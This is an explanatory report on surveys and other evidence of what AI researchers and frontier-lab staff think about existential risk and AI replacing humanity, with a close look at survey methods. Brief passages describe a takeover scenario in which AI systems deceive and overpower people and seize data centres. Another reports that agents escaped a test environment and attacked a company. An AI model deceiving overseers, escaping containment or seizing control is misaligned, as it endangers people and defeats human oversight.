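# What AI lab employees think about existential risk and about AI replacing humanity: the surveys and other evidence

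## What the surveys ask and whom they reach

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It has become common to claim that people who work at these labs think AI might kill everyone, and that some of them would not mind if it did.

The claim about fear reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The claim about not minding has reached fewer people. In an essay for the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price used the name "cheerful apocalyptics" for AI figures who are relaxed about machines displacing people. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about influential people in AI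 who express indifference to humans losing control, or even a preference for it. The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence is usually called successionism. What such people have said is easy to overstate. Landymore retold Price's essay under the headline *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which changed being untroubled by an event into hoping for it.

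### Forecasts, policies and values

People tend to mix up three questions: how likely a catastrophe is (a forecast), what companies and governments should do about it (a policy preference), and whether it would be bad if AI replaced humanity (a value judgment). With AI, a person's answer to one question may not predict their answers to the others. With most other dangers there is no need to separate the questions, since someone who thinks their house may burn down also thinks that would be bad and wants a smoke alarm.

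A survey that asks only how likely AI systems are to take control from humanity does not show whether respondents think this would be bad. Suppose two engineers at the same lab, Mara and Joel, both put the chance of it happening this century at 20%. Mara thinks it would be the worst thing that ever happened. Joel thinks that minds more capable than ours would have a better claim to the future, and he would call the handover a success if people could live out their lives in comfort. Their policy views might not reveal this difference either. Mara may want the lab to speed up because she expects a more careless rival to get there first otherwise, while Joel may want it to slow down so that the successors turn out well.

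The surveys mostly ask for forecasts, but they also include some policy questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. One forecasting question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two policy questions asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and how much society should prioritise safety research compared with now. A high probability on the forecasting question does not determine a respondent's answer to either policy question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey with a more direct policy question: when should we build artificial general intelligence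 (AGI), defined in the questionnaire as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists? The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible".

The surveys hardly cover whether respondents think it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run impact of very advanced AI would be for humanity, and had respondents divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. But the scale gave human extinction as its example of "extremely bad", so respondents didn't get to make that judgment themselves. Mara could put her 20% there, but Joel would have no way to show that he is a successionist. If he marked the handover as bad for humanity, he would hide the fact that he welcomes it, and if he marked it as good, he would be counted with the optimists.

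Field came a little closer to asking about replacement with the statement that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. But people can agree with that without favoring replacement, just as they can think the welfare of cattle is worth protecting without wanting cattle to replace humans.

Some social scientists object to asking researchers for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the practice treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and masks their uncertainty and the other ways they might frame the risk. Their own survey included an open question about what worried each respondent most. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, argues that giving a probability when asked is weak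 evidence that a person holds a stable view of the outcome.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that even unreliable guesses can refute the assumption that nobody in the field is worried. That seems right if the aim is to learn what people believe, because an inaccurate forecast can still be an honest report of someone's opinion. The worry about stability is harder to answer. A question about someone's greatest worry measures something different, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name disinformation because it is already here.

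### What counts as doom

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A nuclear war from which civilisation recovered after two centuries would not qualify, because the loss would not be permanent. *Extinction* means that no human is left, so an engineered virus that killed nine people in ten would not count. *Disempowerment* means that people survive but have no say, as in a world where everyone is fed and housed but AI systems run the governments and companies, and no vote or strike can change their decisions.

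Humans can be disempowered without a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises an argument by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues in which many social systems separately drift away from human influence, and the damage comes from how they interact. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control of the future from humans, whether or not humans survive. In the writer Holden Karnofsky's version, which the same paper quotes, AI systems develop aims that nobody intended, then deceive and overpower people to achieve them. An example would be a group of AI agents that seizes the data centres it runs on and cannot be dislodged.

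Takeover is a way of losing control, while extinction and disempowerment are outcomes, and the terms only partly overlap. A terrorist who wiped out humanity with an AI-designed pathogen would cause extinction without a takeover. Axios explains "doom" as a catch-all for everything from bad actors using AI as a weapon to systems that escape human control, so it covers that case too.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, as in "my p(doom) is 10%". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. The time period also varies. Grace and colleagues asked one version of their question with a limit of 100 years and another with no end date.

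Published lists of such figures need care for the same reason. For Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. Both cite Wikipedia's collection of estimates. He may have changed his mind or been answering two different questions, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone.

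Large surveys give all respondents the same wording, but that wording can cover more than one outcome. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey deliberately added "disempowerment" to "extinction" to cover any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity. She concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability belongs to literal extinction. Shortening the result to "the risk that AI kills everyone" therefore claims more than the answers support.

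### Four groups of people

"The people building AI" could mean any of four groups. *All lab employees* includes those who sell subscriptions, review contracts and recruit staff. The *technical staff* are the lab's researchers and engineers. The *safety staff* are a smaller group who work to find and reduce the dangers of the company's models. *AI researchers at large* are people who publish AI research anywhere, most of whom do not work at a frontier lab. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23% covers all of industry and the public sector, so the share from frontier labs must be smaller.

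The big surveys cover AI researchers in general. Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of frontier-lab employees on either of the two claims, and there are good reasons not to apply one group's figures to another.

People choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes this point about surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI, and compares them to polls of specialists in one branch of philosophy. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched is unlikely to apply for a job preventing it. Field asked respondents how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so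 the exact gap means little, but two points is a large difference on a five-point scale, and averaging the groups together would hide it.

It is hard to adjust the figure for AI researchers at large to estimate what lab staff think, because one can argue for adjusting it in either direction. Lab staff see systems before the public does, which might make them more worried than academics, or less. Their finances and careers also depend on the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that those closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed, and they advise scepticism towards risk assessments by anyone with a financial stake. Views may also differ between labs. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says in a post quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* that the stakes are well understood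 at Anthropic, while many at OpenAI have not taken them in.

A survey at Harvard suggests how much results can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts forecast question to people attending an event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the earlier survey. The attendees had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference. Other differences between the surveys may also have contributed. The Harvard question had an extra qualifying phrase and offered bands instead of a blank, and it was asked after more than two years of further AI progress.

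### Who gets invited and who answers

A survey needs a *sampling frame*, the list of people from which it draws respondents. A company could survey its employees using its staff directory, but outsiders have no such directory for the frontier labs. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list even of AI researchers in general, so they built one from 43,325 papers on an online preprint archive. The papers yielded 165,226 authors, of whom they invited 99,516 at random. Grace and colleagues used people who had published at six leading AI venues within the previous year. Both frames can include lab employees, but only those who publish, so they leave out, for example, an engineer who keeps a training cluster running and has never written a paper.

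A sampling frame can also combine several different groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, together with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn connections and the participants in a Cambridge safety fellowship. The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers, so the safety researchers' answers represent that programme's participants better than safety staff at the labs. A frame can also miss a group that readers assume it includes. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, a survey of safety and strategy researchers, nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation.

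The *response rate* is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it. Grace and colleagues report a rate of 15%. The rate depends on what counts as answering. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who started the survey out of the 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts gives the response rate for the same survey as 4%. Both rates are correct, but only the lower one describes the people whose answers produced the published percentages.

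A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who answer hold similar views to those who don't. When their views differ, the resulting error is called *nonresponse bias*. Imagine a lab of 1,000 people, half of whom are worried about extinction. If 20% of each half reply, the survey gets 100 worried answers and 100 unworried ones, which matches the even split in the lab. If instead 30% of the worried and 10% of the unworried reply, the overall response rate is still 20%, but 150 of the 200 answers come from worried people, and the result wrongly suggests that three-quarters of the lab fears extinction. Readers could not detect this error from the replies alone.

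The same thing can happen with a single question, when people complete the rest of a survey but leave the item on extinction blank. To limit nonresponse bias, AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the topic of its invitation vague, so that people would not come or stay away because of their views on risk. Organisers can also compare those who replied with those who did not on traits they can look up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version of the AI Impacts study, found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the bias comes from differences in opinion, and organisers cannot look up the opinions of people who never replied.

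### Evidence other than surveys

Much of what the public knows about lab employees comes from sources other than surveys. In an interview, a researcher can ask what a person means by an answer, which a tick-box survey doesn't allow. Vael Gates held structured interviews with around 100 AI experts in 2022, and Field later drew survey statements from 42 of them. Sun told Qureshi that she talks off the record with frontier-lab researchers for an hour at a time. That may make people franker, but nobody else can check the transcript. She also chose whom to ask, and they were friends, acquaintances and some strangers.

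Open letters record policy preferences. In the best-known one, from May 2023, the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign it whether they put that risk at 1% or 50%. A missing signature is harder still to interpret, because the employee may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or worried about what a manager would think.

Testimony is what current or former employees say about their work, under their own names or anonymously. It is good evidence of what the speaker thinks and weaker evidence of what colleagues think, and a single post often describes both. Coxon, for example, states his own fear and also says, as quoted by NDTV, that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press.

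Surveys ask little about whether people would welcome replacement by AI, so some of the evidence on how many would consists of guesses by people close to the industry. Sun has offered one, and so has the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, whom Landymore quotes from Price's essay. Both hear such views in their circles, but neither claims to have counted how many people hold them.

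## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of AI ending humanity comes from one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

Only people the team invites can take this survey. The team looks for the email address of everyone on its list of recent authors and writes to everyone it can reach. Since 2023 the six venues have been the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. (Most machine-learning research appears at conferences.) In 2023 the list had about 20,000 people. The team sends an announcement before the invitation and many reminders after it. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the payment was $50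 for about 15 minutes.

No respondent sees every question. Most questions go to a random 5–50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and lets the team put different wordings of a question to comparable groups. If two such groups give clearly different answers, the wording is the likely reason. Certain questions got few answers because few people saw them, but some critics wrongly concluded that most people had skipped them. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and even the most-skipped question got answers from 90%.

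### The first three waves

The 2016 wave had 352 respondents and the 2022 wave had 738, all from NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 wave added four venues, which raised the number to 2,778. Grace and colleagues checked whether this had changed the results and found that the NeurIPS and ICML respondents held very similar opinions to the 2023 sample as a whole.

In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later waves.

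AI Impacts asks researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Although respondents expected such machines sooner, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, as did two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

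### How the wording moved the answers in 2023

The 2023 survey included outcomes as bad as extinction in two places. In one, all respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

Near the end of the survey, each person also got one of three versions of a more direct question. The general version was about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from any future advances in AI, with no end date. The loss-of-control version kept the same outcome but narrowed the cause to humans being unable to control advanced AI systems. The third version was the general one with a 100-year time limit.

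| Version (2023) | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Fewer people put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more when the question was limited to 100 years. This is expected, because a catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than one at any time.

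The loss-of-control answers are odder because this version got a higher probability than the general one, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to picture and so seem more likely. Chance could also explain a gap of four percentage points between groups of this size, although the medians were in the same order in 2022 (5% for the general version, 10% for loss of control) in a much smaller sample of 149 and 162 answers.

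The medians make this gap look bigger than it is. One is double the other, but the share of people answering 10% or more differs by only four percentage points. People tend to give round numbers like 5% or 10% when asked for a probability, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more.

The mean is more informative for the "extremely bad" question. It was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean of 16.2% for the general version. The "extremely bad" question asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should have raised their answers. The format probably lowered them, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, leaving less room for the worst one. The question also didn't mention disempowerment, so someone who feared a world run by machines might have counted that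 as "bad" rather than "extremely bad".

Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of these probabilities. She notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that some respondents wrote in other risks and that, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

### The latest wave

AI Impacts sent out the fourth wave in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. AI Impacts calls the wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own list gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

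According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake. That left 1,580 people, or about 8% of the addresses.

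On the general version of the extinction question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions, which drew 1,489 answers in total, the mean was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median for the general version therefore doubled in a little over a year, from 5% to 10%, but the rest of the data suggest a modest change in opinion. The mean rose by about two points. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 (pooling that year's three versions in proportion to their sample sizes) to 51% in 2024, which was enough to move the median to 10%. The increase in the share is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size, so opinion probably did shift a little. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two waves, and a change in who answered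 may account for some of the increase.

Expectations about timing moved again too. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2047 to 2042.

These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of summer 2026. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts.

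### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Newspapers can truthfully report the latest result as either 10% or 18%. The figures differ because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the December 2024 respondents said 1% or less, half said 10% or less, and three-quarters said 25% or less. The remaining quarter gave answers as high as 100%.

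These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what the most worried quarter of respondents believes. If the respondents are ordered from least to most worried and split into four equal groups, the overall mean is the average of the four group means. For a mean of 18.2%, the group means must add up to 4 × 18.2 = 72.8.

The most worried quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or something like it at between 37% and 62% on average. This range can be worked out from the other three quarters' answers, because the four groups' averages must add up to 72.8%, four times the overall mean. If everyone in the lower three groups answered at the top of their group's range, those groups would average 1%, 10% and 25%, and the top group would have to average 36.8%. If they all answered at the bottom, the lower three groups would average 0%, 1% and 10%, and the top group would have to average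 61.8%. The most worried quarter therefore contributes at least half of the overall mean.

None of this affects the median. If everyone in the top group had said 26%, the median would still be 10%, while the mean would fall to about 15% at most. So "AI researchers think there is an 18% chance" describes the typical respondent poorly, since more than half gave a lower number. Saying 10% instead isn't much better, because it leaves out both the people who said 1% or less and the people who think a catastrophe is about as likely as not.

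Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair about the probability, but researchers agree more on some of the other questions.

### What the same researchers think should be done

In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable.

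Opinions on slowing down were much more divided. 35% chose a slower pace of AI progress, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of being overtaken by a rival shouldn't have influenced their answers. Slightly more of them wanted AI to speed up than to slow down, even though nearly half of the group saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

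Part of the explanation is that many respondents think both very good and very bad outcomes are possible. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Someone with these views might hope that faster progress would bring cures and wealth sooner, and think the danger is about the same at any speed.

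The team also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. 44% said "to a large extent" and another 11% said "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of the general public, as Grace and colleagues suggest. A researcher can hold this view and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

The team also described computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. A majority of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and a majority thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

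### Industry, academia and the frontier labs

The survey provides little information on how opinion varies by employer. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the median answer on existential risk in 2023 was at least 5% both among respondents in industry and among those in academia. This counts against the idea that only academics with no stake in the technology are worried, or only company researchers who want their products to sound powerful.

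The published comparison doesn't show what people at frontier labs think, because its "industry" category includes both a researcher at Anthropic and someone who improves product recommendations for a retailer. An industry median of "at least 5%" would also fit a wide range of opinion at the labs, because a small group can differ greatly from the rest of industry without moving the median.

The people who ran the 2024 wave think it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies. According to Portfolio, they think so because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. The problem gets worse as labs become more secretive. A researcher who moves from a university to a lab and stops publishing drops off the list within a year or two, so the survey misses people whose views this report is about.

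Respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, and they also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Seniority had little effect on the probability of an extremely bad outcome. People who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher probabilities, which might be because thinking about the subject makes people worried, or because worried people think about it more.

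### Did worried people answer more often?

In 2023, 85% of the people invited did not take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarizes the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the published figures may be too high because researchers who aren't very concerned about the risks may never have opened the survey.

A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey like this. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. They also checked for signs of bias in several ways.

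Hardly anyone left the 2023 survey on seeing the questions about extinction, as 95% of those who started it finished. Grace works out in the AI Impacts FAQ that even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried, including them would leave the median at 5%. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished.

About 15% of people who look at the survey questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages before they have to enter an answer, and only the third mentions extinction.

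The team compared respondents with non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate makes the published figure slightly too low.

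Recipients might also have recognised AI Impacts as part of the AI safety community. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group known for its warnings about AI), and some with none. Response rates were similar across the logos, at 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

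Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about AI risk, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about it. Respondents were asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who chose the two lowest answers, and so had talked about it a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

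This shows that committed worriers do not produce the 5% median by themselves. But getting the same median is a fairly weak test, because many respondents gave exactly 5%, and removing a fair number of people from either end leaves the median unchanged. Grace's own worst case illustrates this, since the person at the 45th percentile also said 5%. Comparing how many people in each group answered 10% or more would detect smaller differences.

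The test also can't detect a bias in the other direction, where people who find talk of the future of AI silly delete the email. They may have thought very little about the subject, but they may not resemble the people who had thought little about it and still replied. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Twelve replied, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions: they didn't want to help the case for slowing AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of current problems. Some people therefore do decline because of their opinions, but twelve answers out of thousands are too few to estimate how common this is.

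### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey asks about extinction, arguing that the framing itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The article also discusses effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has come to focus on AI as an existential threat. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

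The survey's results partly support these critics, because the extinction figures alone would mislead a reader about what AI researchers worry about most. About half of the 2023 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranked only seventh.

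But the results don't show that the framing created the worry about extinction. AI Impacts notes in its FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents could answer 0% when asked about extinction, and a quarter of those in 2024 answered 1% or less.

The suspicion about money is easier to check, because the team has published the questions and the anonymised data, so readers can look for slanted wording themselves. The journal version names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and both have long paid for work on the risks of advanced AI. Grace replies that such funding is easy to get, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

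Respondents who write 5% may only mean that the probability is small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who did not. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a good reply for respondents who said 10% or 25%, but it is less convincing for those who had never considered the question and had to come up with a number on the spot.

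The most basic objection, from O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, is that such surveys treat AI researchers as forecasters. The AI Impacts team agrees that researchers are not forecasters, and in its own data the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The team asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. These seem to be nearly the same event, since an occupation is made up of tasks. In 2023 the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2024 those dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. Also in 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability for a given year.

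Grace defends the survey by arguing that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of the people in charge. This is reasonable, but people who contradict themselves by decades about when a machine will be able to do their job can't be relied on to distinguish a 5% risk of extinction from a 10% one. The survey is more reliable as a record of opinion. Across four wordings of the question in 2023, the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction varied only between 38% and 51%.

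## Surveys of AI researchers that worded the question differently

All four of those wordings mentioned extinction and called for a probability. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. About 3% of those who answered mentioned existential risk.

The UCL figure can't directly contradict the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10%, because it is a share of people and the medians are probabilities.

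### The open question at University College London

The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) covered the first results, with the caveat that people had answered before there were reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before replying). O'Donovan and colleagues published their analysis of the written answers in March 2026.

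This survey's respondents are a broader group than those of AI Impacts. The team invited people who had written preprints in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or language processing, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The questionnaire was only in English, and the team did not pay respondents.

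The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and came up with 65 categories, which the team refined to 51 before sorting the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories. For example, an answer about mass unemployment and a handful of companies owning everything would count under both jobs and power concentration. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into roughly 1.4 categories.

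| Category (selected) | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or others using AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
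| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worry about AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the categories of worry, with about 126 answers. The most common category accounted for only about one answer in ten.

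### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% depends on how the team sorted answers into categories, and several other categories cover related fears. More people wrote about alignment and control than about existential risk. Someone who fears that we will lose control of advanced AI may well be thinking of the same catastrophe as someone who writes "human extinction", but their answers could be put in different categories. Disempowerment also had its own category, although AI Impacts counts permanent and severe disempowerment together with extinction.

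The five categories closest to the subject are existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12%, but some answers may fall into several categories, so the share of people who mentioned at least one could be as low as 4%. Even 12% would overstate the share who fear extinction, because the team's example of an answer about advanced AI only calls AGI the most interesting topic, and a worry about alignment can be about a biased hiring tool.

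The misuse categories have the opposite problem, because they may include unstated fears of extinction. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse said what kind they had in mind. One person may have been thinking of students cheating and another of terrorists designing a virus. AI Impacts' general question covers extinction from either an engineered virus or a rogue machine. Some respondents were specific, including one who rejected the idea of an AI going rogue and worried about how armies and companies would use much less intelligent systems.

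Karanam did most of the coding of answers into categories and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how often a second reader would have put an answer in the same category. Subjectivity hardly matters for a phrase like "human extinction", but a second reader could easily draw the line between misuse and malicious use, or between safety and alignment, in a different place.

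What people wrote also depended on whether they expected AGI. About half of the respondents thought it was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Worry about existential risk or alignment came up in 5% of the first group's answers and 1% of the second's, while hype came up in 2% and 10%. The UCL team did not define AGI, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the term means. But it makes sense that people who think AGI may never arrive don't worry most about what it will do.

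### Universities and companies

Karanam reports that the 3% was consistent between researchers in academia and in industry, but doesn't give the two figures.

At most 23% of respondents worked in industry. If they answered the open question as often as everyone else, they wrote about 855 answers, and 3.4% of those would be 29. With so few, the true share among industry researchers could be from about 2% to 5%. The result rules out a large gap between universities and companies, but not a moderate one.

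Researchers in companies brought up existential risk about as often as academics did, but the two groups differed on other subjects. Company researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% in universities and research organisations), and almost none of them named the environment. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

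Like the AI Impacts figures for industry, this is weak evidence of what staff at the frontier labs think, because they can only be a small part of the group.

### How 3% and 10% can describe the same people

Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity. Three of them worry about this more than anything else, and the other 97 worry more about problems such as misinformation or unemployment. Only 3% would name existential risk in answer to an open question about their greatest worry, but their median answer would still be 10% if they were asked for its probability.

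In the UCL survey, far fewer researchers raised some concerns when they had to name their single greatest worry, without suggested answers, than when they were asked about them directly. A large majority said they were concerned that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, but only 3.8% mentioned inequality in the open question. More than 65% wanted limits on the text and images that companies may use to train their models, but only 1.1% named training data as their greatest worry. A low percentage in the open question therefore doesn't mean that few researchers care about the issue.

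The 3% therefore doesn't support a headline like "97% of AI researchers aren't worried about extinction". O'Donovan and colleagues describe it more carefully, as the share who prioritise existential risks. They interpret it as evidence that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people deploy it. That fairly describes what most respondents wrote about, but we can't infer from it what probability they would give to something worse.

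A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Someone who took that estimate literally and worried about dangers in proportion to their expected harm would be unlikely to name misinformation first. Since few researchers name extinction, either they don't worry in proportion to expected harm or they don't put much trust in their estimates.

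Both are probably true to some extent. People often worry more about what is close and likely than about what would be worst. Many drivers would say their biggest worry about their car is the next repair bill, even though they know a fatal crash is possible and would be worse. But some of the 5% answers were surely numbers that people came up with on the spot.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey found a similar pattern within a single sample, where a catastrophe from badly set AI goals ranked only seventh among respondents' concerns. The contrast with UCL's results is therefore unlikely to come only from the two teams reaching different people.

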